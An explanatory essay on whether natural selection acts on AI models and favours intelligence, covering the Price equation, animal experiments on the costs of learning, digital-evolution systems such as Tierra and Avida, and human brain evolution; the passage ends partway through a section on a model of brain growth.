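# Does natural selection act on machine intelligence, and does it make it grow?

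## What natural selection is, and the three questions about machines

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain how living species change. The English writer Samuel Butler applied the idea to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. The letter treated machinery as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals.

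Butler traced the descent of machinery from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He thought watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct. Some machines had useless parts, which he compared to rudimentary organs and took as marks of descent. He suggested that usefulness to people had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. In a letter to *The Press*, he wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", because people were daily giving machines more self-regulating power, which would be to them what intellect is to humans. He also saw that the comparison was weak because people built machines, which did not reproduce. He thought this would stay in human hands, at least until machines acquired reproductive organs of a kind he could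 hardly imagine. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, and it is hard to tell how far he was joking.

Butler gave no reason why selection among machines should lead towards intelligence in particular. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich observe that many early forecasts of machine evolution assumed that natural selection drives life towards perfection, meaning greater complexity and intelligence. They call that view simplistic and outdated.

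Three questions need separate answers. Does natural selection generally raise intelligence? Does it act on machines, or do people simply design them? And what can we learn about machines from humans, in whom selection did produce high intelligence? Answering yes to one tells us little about the others. Selection could act strongly on AI systems but favour cheap or agreeable ones over clever ones. Machines could also become very intelligent with hardly any selection, because engineers keep finding ways to make them more intelligent.

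### What selection requires

Most discussions of whether something evolves by natural selection start from a short list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- *Variation.* Individuals in a population differ from one another.
- *Differential reproduction.* Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
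- *Heredity.* There is a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to later generations.

While all three hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will change.

In 1970 he required fitness, the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves, to pass from parent to offspring. This condition is stricter than necessary, and he later corrected it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) shows why with an example in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose that tall people in one generation have more children than short people, and that tall parents have tall children. Average height rises in the next generation even if tall and short people then have equal numbers of children. Height only has to be heritable, meaning that offspring resemble their parents in height more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. The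 copying need not be accurate.

The list does not require DNA or a struggle over scarce resources, though people associate both with evolution. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes or because of culture. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

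Natural selection does not even require life. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a tube with an enzyme that copies RNA and the chemical building blocks for new copies. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, and under certain conditions the mutant molecules copied faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical in the tube, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number and the mutant took 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute. So the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, and it was not a better molecule in general. Fitness always depends on surroundings, and it is different from quality or intelligence. Selection acted on the RNA without giving it any intelligence.

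Many processes meet conditions this loose. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition, but they consider it a poor example of natural selection because people with foresight make so many of the choices. Natural selection still requires reproduction, however. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies of disease faster than the others and no individual has offspring. The mix of types changes, but he judges such culling to be only a fragment of natural selection. A company that trains ten models and deletes nine has culled them, but whether anything has evolved depends on what the company or anyone else then makes from the survivor.

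### Chance, design and learning

Populations also change by luck, which biologists call drift. Land snails of the species *Cepaea nemoralis* have pink, brown or yellow shells, and the mix differs from place to place. Yellow may be common in one field because predators there overlook yellow shells, which would be selection, or because the few snails that founded the colony happened to be yellow, which would be drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates drift with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person who draws many balls will get roughly the proportions in the urn, but a small handful can be very different. Over many rounds the proportions wander, and they wander more when the handfuls are small.

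In drift, variants differ and pass on their differences, but the differences don't affect which variant leaves more copies. Jeler's *Two kinds of drift* describes a continuing dispute among philosophers over whether drift and selection are two processes or two aspects of one. Both can produce the same outcome, so the spread of a variant does not by itself show that the variant was fitter. If hundreds of programmers build on one AI model only because a well-known colleague happened to try it before its equally good rivals, that model has spread by something close to drift.

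Design is harder to separate from selection. A designer works out beforehand what a thing should do and builds it to do that, whereas selection needs no foresight. Yet people have long combined the two in breeding, or artificial selection, by choosing which variants reproduce. Godfrey-Smith says the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. He also rejects the common idea that variation must be random. Selection can act on variants that someone or something has steered in a useful direction, though it then explains less of the result.

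George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in the 1960s, wanted a definition of selection wide enough for all such cases. In *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published after his death (Price 1995), he counted as selection any process in which the amount each item contributes to a later set depends non-randomly on some property of that item. The cause may be a natural force or a person's deliberate choice, but random picking does not count.

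On this view a machine can come from both design and selection, and the useful question is how much each contributed. If an engineer makes a hundred random changes to a program, one at a time, and keeps the version that works best, selection found the improvement. Suppose instead that she works out what is wrong and writes one corrected version, which everybody copies in place of the old one. The corrected version still spreads by selection, since it leaves more copies, but the improvement came from her reasoning.

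Learning within a lifetime is also different from natural selection. When a dog learns to open a gate, the dog changes but the heritable make-up of dogs does not. Some psychologists still describe learning as another sort of selection. The psychologist A. Charles Catania traces this idea to B. F. Skinner, who studied how the consequences of an action make an animal more or less likely to repeat it. On that account, the competing variants are actions within one animal. Price also listed trial-and-error learning among his examples of selection. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because the population consists of actions, and a learned trick reaches other dogs only if they pick it up by imitation or some other route. Both points matter for AI, because training a model looks at first more like learning than like breeding.

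### The Price equation

The Price equation, which Price (1970) introduced in *Selection and Covariance*, makes it possible to put numbers on these distinctions. It splits the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next into two parts. The selection part is large when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission part is the average difference between parents and their copies, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

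In the notation of Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, and with both sides divided by average fitness, the formula is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's trait value and w is the number of copies it leaves. A bar over a letter means the population average. Δz is the difference in trait value between an individual's copies and the individual, and E means the average over the parents. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of the product wz minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when individuals with higher trait values tend to leave more copies.

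Each parent contributes w copies with trait value z + Δz, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives E(wΔz) / w̄ + E(wz) / w̄ − z̄, and the last two terms together equal Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Suppose three variants of a program score 10, 20 and 30 on a test. People copy each of the two weaker variants once and the strongest twice, then delete the originals.

| Variant | Score | Copies left | Score of copies, if exact | Score of copies, if each loses 1 point |
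|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| C | 30 | 2 | 30 | 29 |
| Population average | 20 | 1.33 | 22.5 | 21.5 |

With exact copying, the average rises from 20 to 22.5. In the equation, multiplying each score by its number of copies gives 10, 20 and 60, which average 30. The average number of copies, 4/3, times the average score, 20, is about 26.67. The covariance is the difference, about 3.33, and dividing it by 4/3 gives 2.5. The transmission part is zero because no program improved, so the whole gain came from a change in the mix of programs. Price's 1970 paper gives a similar example. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, the average IQ of those who pass will differ from that of those who enrolled, though nobody's IQ has changed.

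If every copy loses one point in the copying, the selection part is still 2.5 but the transmission part is −1, so the average rises only to 21.5. A loss of 2.5 points per copy would cancel the selection part and leave the average at 20, even though people had favoured the best variant. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, taken from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the richer members of a population have more children but children tend to end up poorer than their parents, so average wealth stays the same. Among the three programs, the balance would not last. If people kept copying by the same rule, with a 2.5-point loss each time, variant C's descendants would crowd out the rest. The selection part would shrink as the programs became more alike, and the average would begin to fall in the third round.

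The transmission part can be positive too. If engineers improve each copy by 5 points as they make it, the average goes from 20 to 27.5, and selection accounts for only a third of the gain. Crediting natural selection for improvements in machines therefore requires some estimate of its share.

Researchers have long disagreed about how useful the Price equation is. Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues have compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side, which is true but doesn't help. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that the remark would help a child who had never seen the game. He agrees that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing without further assumptions, but he values it because it defines selection exactly and in full generality. That seems right. Given records of which programs people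 copied and how the copies differed, the equation can split a past change into the part due to selection and the part due to those differences. It can't predict next year's change on its own, because both the numbers of copies and the differences may have changed by then.

The copy numbers in the table are counts of what happened, and variant C may just have been lucky. Gardner replaces the actual number of copies with the expected number, averaged over everything that might have happened, so that the covariance measures selection without the effects of chance. Nobody could work out the expected numbers from three programs copied once. That takes many copies, or a good understanding of why people choose one program over another.

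### AI models and the meaning of intelligence

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large collections of numbers, which developers produce in stages. Engineers choose a design, gather text and other data, and usually start with random numbers. In pretraining, a method called gradient descent changes the numbers step by step, each time in the direction that most reduces the model's error at predicting the next piece of text. The developer then adjusts the numbers further, using examples of good answers and scores from people or automatic checks. After testing, the developer releases the model, either as a service on its own computers or as a file that anyone can download. People who download the file often modify it by training it a little more on their own data, shrinking it or blending it with another model, and other people modify those versions in turn. Sooner or later the developer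 replaces the model with a successor. The successor may start from the old numbers or from new random ones, but it normally reuses code, data and know-how, and it may learn partly from text that the older model produced. A "copy" of a model could thus be a duplicate file, a modified version, or a successor that shares little more than the code, data and know-how used to make it.

Intelligence here means the ability to solve a wide range of problems. Nobody can measure that directly across snails, people and computer programs, so researchers use stand-ins. For animals, and above all for extinct ones, the usual stand-in is brain size, because skulls preserve a record of it. Brain size is a rough guide, since elephants and sperm whales have much heavier brains than humans, partly because their bodies are much bigger, and size reveals little about how brain cells connect. For AI models, the usual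 stand-in is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with answers that researchers can check. Scores can rise because the training data included the test questions, or because developers trained their models on very similar tasks. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer separate them.

Selecting for one trait can also change another that tends to occur with it. In Price's example, a prospector picks up pieces of rock because he can see gold in them. If silver tends to occur in the same rock, he collects silver too without looking for it, and how much he collects depends on how closely the two metals occur together. Similarly, when buyers choose AI models by their benchmark scores, how much general ability they get depends on how closely it correlates with the scores.

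## When selection favours greater intelligence and when it does not

Selection raises intelligence only where a little more of it leads, on balance, to more offspring. A cleverer animal may find food that others miss, avoid predators or win more mates. But it also needs energy to build and run its brain, time to grow and learn, and luck to survive its early mistakes. If these needs outweigh the benefits, selection favours less intelligent animals.

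Selection increases an ability as long as one more unit of it adds more offspring than its drawbacks remove. Suppose an amount x of the ability adds 4√x offspring, so that each unit helps less than the one before, and its drawbacks remove x offspring. The net gain is greatest at x = 4. Below 4, animals with more of the ability leave more offspring, so the selection part of the Price equation is positive, and above 4 it is negative. A population that has reached 4 stays near it however long selection continues. If food becomes scarce and the loss doubles to 2x, the best value drops to 1 and selection lowers the ability. These formulas are invented, and in real cases the net gain can have several peaks, so a population may settle on a low one.

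The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but accounts for about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest, roughly 300 kilocalories a day. Concentrating hard adds little to this. In early childhood the brain's share is well over half, and human children grow more slowly in those years than other young primates do. Human ancestors evolved larger brains in spite of this, which suggests that the benefits outweighed these disadvantages.

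Most animals learn only moderately well. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* gives three possible explanations. There may be no selection for better learning, the animals may lack heritable differences for selection to act on, or the disadvantages of better learning may outweigh the benefits. Breeding experiments help to tell these explanations apart, because a population that quickly becomes better at learning must already have had the heritable differences.

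### What learning costs flies, guppies and other animals

Mery and Kawecki (2002) selected fruit flies for learning over 51 generations in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*. The flies could lay eggs on either of two fruit jellies, one of which the researchers had made bitter with quinine. A few hours later the researchers offered both jellies again without the quinine and raised the next generation from the eggs laid on the jelly that had never been bitter. Flies that remembered the bad taste therefore left more offspring. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies were markedly better at avoiding the once-bitter jelly, and the improvement carried over to unfamiliar foods.

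Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, then looked for a disadvantage to better learning. They made larvae compete for food and found that larvae from the better-learning populations consistently did worse than larvae from control populations. Crossing the selected populations with one another did not remove the disadvantage, so inbreeding could not explain it. The competition did not depend on learning, so the ability harmed larvae whether or not they used it. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from populations selected for learning also had lifespans about 15% shorter. Conversely, flies from populations selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, although this difference disappeared with age.

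Learning ability can also decline when it becomes more of a burden or less useful. According to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), fly populations that adapted to poor food became worse at learning. The New York Times (2014) described an experiment in which the biologists Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy. Males normally fight off rivals and choose among females on rotting fruit. After a few dozen generations without that rivalry, the males were worse at learning.

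The best-known experiment on brain size itself used guppies, a small tropical fish. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* describes how Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues started with 75 breeding pairs in each of three separate stocks. The researchers could measure a brain only by killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then scored each parent by comparing its brain size with the size expected for a fish of its length, and added the two parents' scores. They founded the large-brained lines with offspring of the top 20% of pairs and the small-brained lines with offspring of the bottom 20%.

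After two generations, brains in the two sets of lines differed in size by about 9%. Large-brained females did better on a test of learning about numbers. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced about a fifth fewer young, even though the researchers fed them well. The smaller guts fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995. Under this hypothesis, as a larger brain evolves, other organs that use a lot of energy shrink to compensate. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies, because other species may meet the brain's energy needs in other ways.

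Biologists also dispute whether the larger brains made the fish cleverer. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged that reading of the number test, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reported no such effect when 96 females had to keep relearning which choice brought food. By the fifth generation, the large- and small-brained lines had differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. Brain size predicts some abilities and not others, even within one species.

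The benefit of a larger brain also depends on the animal's sex and environment. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* describes an experiment in which large-brained and small-brained guppies lived in artificial streams with a predatory fish for five months. Large-brained females survived 13.5% better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no clear difference to male survival. In a tank without predators, the large-brained females would have had the disadvantages of a larger brain without this benefit.

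In some species the costs are small or hard to find. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps from lines bred for fast learning with wasps from control lines. They lived equally long, stored as much fat and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a cost was that the fast learners' descendants slowly returned to the old level of learning once selection stopped. But in *The quick are the dead*, pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild than quicker birds. That is only a correlation, and the quick birds may have differed in other ways.

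### Brains that shrank or disappeared

Selection can remove a brain that is no longer useful. A young sea squirt looks like a tiny tadpole and uses a brain of fewer than 200 neurons to find a place to settle. It then attaches itself head first and breaks down most of its nervous system. The adult feeds by filtering seawater and has only a simple cluster of nerve cells. This loss happens within each animal's life rather than over generations, but it shows an animal keeping a brain only for the stage when it has to find its way.

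Some parasites have lost their nervous systems. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites that mostly infect fish, descend from relatives of jellyfish and have no nerve cells. Dicyemids, worm-like creatures of a few dozen cells that live in the kidneys of octopuses, have none either. A parasite inside a host has food all around it and few decisions to make, so nerve cells would mostly waste energy. Clams and mussels lost the head that their ancestors had, while octopuses, which are also molluscs, evolved the largest brains of any invertebrate.

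Animals that still need brains can evolve smaller ones. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived for millions of years on Majorca with no predators and limited food. Its brain was about half as large as those of similar-sized mainland relatives. Domestic pigs, which people feed and protect, have brains about a third smaller than those of wild boar of the same body weight.

### Upward trends by chance and by a steady push

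The largest brains today are nevertheless far larger than any that existed 500 million years ago. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued against reading such growth as a general tendency of evolution. Life began close to the simplest form a living thing can take, so lineages had little room to become simpler. Even aimless change would therefore spread them towards greater complexity, and the most complex creature alive would become more complex over time. Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers about between a wall and a gutter, and who ends up in the gutter because the wall stops him on the other side.

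In a simple model, 1,000 lineages all start at the lower limit. In each round, every lineage moves up or down one step with equal chance, except that a lineage at the limit can only move up. After 100 rounds, about half the lineages are still within six steps of the limit and the average is about eight steps above it, but the highest has probably climbed more than 30. After 400 rounds, all these distances will have roughly doubled. Someone who looked only at the highest lineage in each round would see steady progress, although each lineage above the limit was always as likely to fall as to rise.

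The biologist Daniel McShea (1994), in *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, called such a trend passive, and called a trend driven if change upwards is more common throughout. He suggested three ways to tell them apart:

- See whether the minimum rises along with the maximum, as it usually will in a driven trend.
- Compare ancestors with their descendants and count whether increases outnumber decreases.
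- Look at a group of species that lives well away from the lower limit. In a passive trend its members should spread evenly in both directions, and in a driven trend they should lean upwards like the rest.

Life as a whole looks passive by the minimum test, since bacteria are still here and far outnumber everything else. Selection could still have produced some large brains. It can push one lineage toward larger brains and another toward smaller ones, for local reasons, and the combined result will look like aimless spreading.

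Selection seems to have steadily favoured larger brains in some mammal lineages, but not in mammals in general. Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar (2010) compared relative brain size with date of appearance in 511 living and fossil species. Relative brain size increased over time in some groups and hardly at all in others, and it increased most in groups whose living members are more social. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues (2022) examined mammal skulls from soon after the extinction of the dinosaurs. For about ten million years, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains, so relative brain size fell.

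### Repeated evolution and arms races

Complex cognition has evolved several times, which is the best evidence that it was not a lucky accident of one lineage. Chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites, New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and octopuses open jars and carry coconut shells to use as shelters. Apes and crows last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and both split from the octopus lineage more than 500 million years ago. Their brains are also very different. Crows lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, and most of an octopus's 500 million or so neurons are in its arms. It seems that quite different animals met conditions in which the benefits of extra ability outweighed its drawbacks, and that more than one kind of nervous system could provide that ability.

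The repeated evolution of high intelligence is weaker evidence that selection generally favours it. Apes, crows, octopuses, elephants, dolphins and parrots are a handful among many thousands of lineages, most of which never became highly intelligent. They also all descend from ancestors that already had nerve cells, so their history cannot show how likely the earlier steps were.

An arms race could keep selection favouring greater intelligence. If predators become better at outwitting prey, prey need to become better at escaping, and predators then gain from improving again. In the calculation at the start of this section, the benefit of an ability would depend on how much of it an animal's rivals had, and the best level would rise as the rivals improved. This idea fits the male flies that got worse at learning when they no longer had rivals, and the large-brained female guppies that survived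 among predators.

Many arms races do not involve intelligence. Some newts have evolved stronger and stronger poison while the snakes that eat them have evolved stronger resistance. The drawbacks of further improvement also grow as a race continues, and they can stop it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points to computer viruses and antivirus software, which have raced for decades without either winning permanently. An arms race therefore explains why some ability keeps improving, but that ability could be speed, poison or disguise as easily as problem-solving.

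### Tierra: selection for copying alone

Researchers can evolve programs inside a computer, which lets them follow a race of this kind from its beginning and rerun it under different rules. The ecologist Thomas Ray created one of the first systems for doing this, a simulated computer called Tierra, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Each run began with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Random errors changed the programs and their copies. Memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and when it filled up, Tierra automatically deleted programs, usually the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

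Parasites soon appeared. One changed digit could cause a program to miscalculate its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so that its offspring lacked the part that does the copying. Such a program could reproduce only by running a neighbour's copying code, but it was shorter and therefore quicker to copy. Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that got past the resistance. Other programs tricked parasites into copying them. Ray (1993), in *How I created life in a virtual universe*, described the result as an ever-escalating race. It eventually led to programs that could reproduce only in groups, and to 27-instruction cheaters that exploited the groups.

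Programs became much shorter in some runs because of a rule that Ray could change, which gave every program an equal slice of processor time. Under this rule, a short program has an advantage because it has fewer instructions to copy. *Evolutionary Optimization* reports that programs shrank to 22 instructions in the best run, while other runs got stuck at 27 or 30. The 22-instruction program needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, about a sixth of the 839 that the ancestor needed.

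Shorter programs were not always simpler. *Complex Structures* describes Ray's runs with a newer set of instructions, in which an 82-instruction ancestor gave rise to programs of 23 to 43 instructions. The longest of these was the most efficient for its size, using 3.33 processor steps to copy each instruction, against about 5 for the 23-instruction programs and 8.39 for the ancestor. It copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of the ancestor's one, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished.

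When Ray gave longer programs proportionally more processor time, so that size neither helped nor hindered them, programs stayed at 80-odd instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion simulation steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. Under a rule that favoured large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Program length in Tierra thus depended heavily on how Ray shared out processor time. Programs evolved cleverer ways of copying themselves and of living off other programs' copying, but none became intelligent, since Tierra rewarded nothing except getting copied.

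### Avida: a hard skill and the easier ones below it

Avida, a later system, added a reward for solving problems. For *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues filled each simulated world with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but not compute anything. A program that evolved to perform one of nine logic functions received more processor time and so reproduced faster. The reward rose with difficulty, so the easiest functions doubled a program's speed and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and marks every position where they agree. To perform it, a program must use the only logic instruction available at least five times, together with the right instructions for reading, storing and writing.

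The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned extra processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more different programs on average than those rewarded for all nine functions, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. But a program halfway to EQU gained no advantage from its progress, so selection did not preserve it. No single simpler function was essential, since at least one population evolved EQU whichever one or two simpler functions the researchers left unrewarded.

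In one population that the researchers traced step by step, fitness did not rise steadily. EQU first appeared 111 steps after the ancestor, and the mutation just before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful change had been necessary. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions.

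Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such useful steps. That is a fair reply if the question is whether selection can build something complex. But Avida cannot show whether nature or a market rewards every step towards general intelligence, because the researchers chose the rewards. Changing environments can also help. According to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, some patterns of change in Avida led to programs whose descendants adapted faster to new conditions.

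### Programs that start from noise

Tierra and Avida each began with a program that a person had written, but in the experiments of *Computational Life* (2024), self-copying programs arose from random code. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added problems to solve. They filled a simulated world with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each and divided it into 32 areas. In each area the task was to calculate a particular polynomial, a formula such as x² + 3x. A program that answered correctly always got a chance to run together with another program, while one that failed got that chance 30% of the time. Even then, a program spread only if its own code happened to write a copy of itself over its partner.

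Selection at first worked against problem-solving, because copying and calculating competed for the same 32 bytes. The first successful copiers used all 32 for copying. As they spread, they wiped out programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later a copier that needed only a few bytes took over, which left room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again. Compact copiers also took over when there were no tasks, because they survived mutations better, but this took longer.

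As in Avida, the harder problems needed stepping stones. When the researchers gave the whole population a single task, 32 times as many programs worked on it as in one area. Yet across all 32 tasks, such populations solved at most 15, and only the simplest. Extra credit for nearly right answers made no significant difference. Populations spread across areas with different tasks did far better when about 5% of encounters were between programs drawn from anywhere in the world, which let code that solved an easy task reach an area with a harder one. With no mixing between areas, or with ten times as much, they solved fewer of the harder tasks. This adds to the Avida result, because here only simpler skills that were useful in themselves helped, and extra credit for being close to the answer did not.

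The programs also solved more of the harder tasks when the researchers built copying into the system, which freed all 32 bytes for calculation. AI models are in a similar position, since people usually copy them and a model needs no machinery to copy itself.

In newer experiments, programs must also live together. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), programs had limited energy and had to earn it by solving tasks jointly. Self-copying programs still arose, and strategies that did not destroy other programs became established among them. Selection in such a world can favour the ability to coexist with others as well as the ability to calculate.

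Cicala and colleagues also directly tested the effect of penalising programs for the time they took to solve a task. Each step reduced the advantage of a correct answer. At the highest penalty, a program that used all 512 permitted steps would have been no better off than one that failed. Solutions appeared as often as before, but the programs took fewer steps, mainly because they had evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer.

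## What selection did to human intelligence, and what it is doing now

*Australopithecus*, a genus of upright-walking apes that lived in Africa between about four and two million years ago, had a brain roughly as large as a chimpanzee's. The human brain is about three times that size. Researchers have to use brain volume, measured as the space inside the skull, as a proxy for intelligence for most of this history.

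The volumes in this table come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. The dates are approximate.

| Species or group | Years ago | Brain volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | 4 to 2 million | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* and similar early *Homo* | 2.3 to 1.5 million | 500–750 |
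| Early *Homo erectus* at Dmanisi, Georgia | 1.8 million | 550–775 |
| Later *Homo erectus* | from 1.5 million | 900–1,150 |
| *Homo naledi*, South Africa | 300,000 | 465–610 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 (average) |
| *Homo floresiensis*, Indonesia | 100,000 to 50,000 | 430 |
| *Homo sapiens* of the Upper Palaeolithic | 45,000 to 12,000 | 1,499 (average of 29 skulls) |
| *Homo sapiens*, usual figure | | 1,350 |

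Human brains grew unevenly. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, drew on fourteen earlier studies and found four phases. Volume changed little from about 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. Brains at first grew largely in step with bodies, and grew more independently of body weight only in the last 500,000 years or so.

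Gingerich also estimated that average brain volume typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is normal for animals studied in the wild. (The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ, is 100 to 150 ml for human brain volume.) The last phase added about 500 ml, or four standard deviations. If every generation had changed by 0.15 in the same direction, that would have taken fewer than 30 generations, well under a thousand years. It took almost 700,000 years, so nearly all of these changes must have cancelled out.

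*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that brains grew separately in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*. This is evidence of sustained selection for larger brains, because random drift would be less likely to enlarge brains in several lineages. But small-brained species also survived until recently. *Homo naledi* lived at the same time as Neanderthals, and *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from the island of Flores, made sophisticated tools with a brain roughly as large as a chimpanzee's. *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* argues from its teeth that it descended from *Homo erectus* on Java, whose brain was about twice as large. If so, brain size in this lineage roughly halved on an island, much as it shrank in *Myotragus* on Majorca.

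### Food, company and culture

Most explanations for the growth point to food, to social life or to culture.

On the ecological view, larger brains helped human ancestors find, extract and process food that was hard to get. The best evidence comes from comparing living primates. Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) found that diet predicted a species' brain size but group size did not, and that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Diet also matters because a large brain needs a lot of energy. *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes the proposal that cooking made the growth of the human brain possible by letting the body get more energy from the same food. Cooking would explain how human ancestors could feed a larger brain, but not why a larger brain was useful to them.

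The social brain hypothesis, developed by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, starts from a correlation between brain size and group size among primates. As *From Pleistocene to Holocene* summarises it, the mental demands of living with others limit how many individuals can form a coherent group, and larger brains allowed larger groups. In some versions the main demand is outwitting rivals, which could start an arms race. The evidence is less settled than it once looked, since a comparison by Mark Grabowski and colleagues (2023) found that both diet and sociality affected primate brain size.

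According to the cultural brain hypothesis, brains grew mainly to acquire and store knowledge from other people. The more a group knows, the more its members gain from being able to learn and remember it. Better learners then add to what the group knows, which increases that gain. Simon Reader and Kevin Laland (2002) found that primate species that more often learn from one another, invent new behaviour and use tools tend to have larger brains. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from a demonstration. This suggests people are especially good at learning from others from an early age, though the children had already had two years of human upbringing.

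The timing also gives the cultural account some support. In the Middle Pleistocene, stone tools became complex enough to suggest accumulating knowledge, and people mastered fire and woodworking. That period began about 770,000 years ago, close to the start of Gingerich's last phase of growth.

*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a weakness that all these comparisons share. If brains grew for some other reason, larger brains might then have allowed species to live in larger groups or harsher places, which would produce the same correlation with cause and effect reversed. Human brains also tripled only once, so researchers cannot repeat the event under different conditions.

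### A model in which large brains are a by-product

The biologists Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) tried to get round this problem by building a mathematical model of how brains grow and then changing its conditions. The model follows a woman from birth and divides her body into her brain, ovarian follicles that are about to release eggs, and everything else. All three need energy, and a kilogram of brain needs about ten times as much energy for upkeep as a kilogram of the rest of the body. Her genes set how she divides spare energy among the three at each age. Her brain lets her learn skills, which let her obtain more energy for growth, upkeep and reproduction.

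In the model, a woman can get energy by facing nature alone, working with a partner, competing against another individual, or joining a partner to compete against another pair. Human-sized brains and bodies evolved when about 60% of challenges were against nature alone, 30% were in partnership, 10% were against another pair and none were against another individual. With 80% against nature alone and 20% in partnership, brains and bodies of Neanderthal size evolved. Cooperation by itself made brains smaller, because a woman could rely on her partner's skills instead of growing a brain that needed more energy. Competition could start an arms race, but human-sized brains did not last because they took too much energy.

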